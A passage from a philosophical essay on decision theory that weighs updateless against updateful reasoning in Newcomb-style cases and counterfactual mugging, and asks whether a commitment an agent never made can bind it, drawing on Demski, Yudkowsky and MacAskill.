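dollars on average, so it pays only if p is slightly greater than r. A commenter replied that cooperation among people often resembles Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz suspected that such comparisons depend on treating people as if they cared only about money or comfort. Many already care about integrity, and about the person on the other side.

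The Revenge meets the first fairness condition in Demski and colleagues' theorems because the demon responds only to how the agent would behave, although defenders of one-boxing might call it unfair. An updateless agent has to use its prior to weigh the Revenge against Newcomb's problem, so the case for binding itself in ignorance again depends on how good that prior is.

### A commitment the agent never made

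The critic's argument is about an agent that can foresee a mugging. In Nesov's story, the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, and it has never bound itself or adopted a plan. At most, it could say that it would have committed itself if it had thought of it in time.

Such a hypothetical commitment doesn't bind the way a real one does. If someone would have promised to help a friend move house but was never asked, they break no promise by staying at home. Schwarz's agent likewise has no plan to execute. A resolute agent has none either, since it keeps to a plan because it adopted that plan.

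The updateless reply is that an agent should pay whether or not it committed to paying beforehand. Two people might have the same prior, but only one happened to think about Omega the night before the toss and resolved to pay. It seems arbitrary that this person should pay and the other refuse, when Omega would reward both for the same disposition. Yudkowsky draws the updateless conclusion when he denies that rational choice is about doing best in the one situation that turned out to be real. An updateful philosopher can also avoid the arbitrariness by saying that neither person has a reason to pay, unless the resolution changed the payoffs or character of the person who made it.

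Demski offers a different defence, based on what an agent is. He opposes a view William MacAskill has expressed, that betraying the other player can be the right act even though the right sort of person cooperates. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, as an animal's organs do, and that good advice should not set those decisions against one another. On this view, a theory under which an agent should bind its later self against that self's will fails to treat the two selves as one agent.

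This explains why self-binding looks like a defect, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should pay Omega. Once each possible self knows how the coin fell, paying makes the heads self richer and the tails self poorer, so no choice suits both. Demski allows that an agent may refuse without being in conflict with itself if it cares only about the real world and treats the result of the toss as part of what it is trying to learn about its own values.

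A real commitment also has definite terms, because the agent chose when to bind itself and did so with what it knew then. The terms of a hypothetical commitment depend on what we imagine the earlier self to have known, so anyone who appeals to one has to choose that state of knowledge afterwards and justify the choice.
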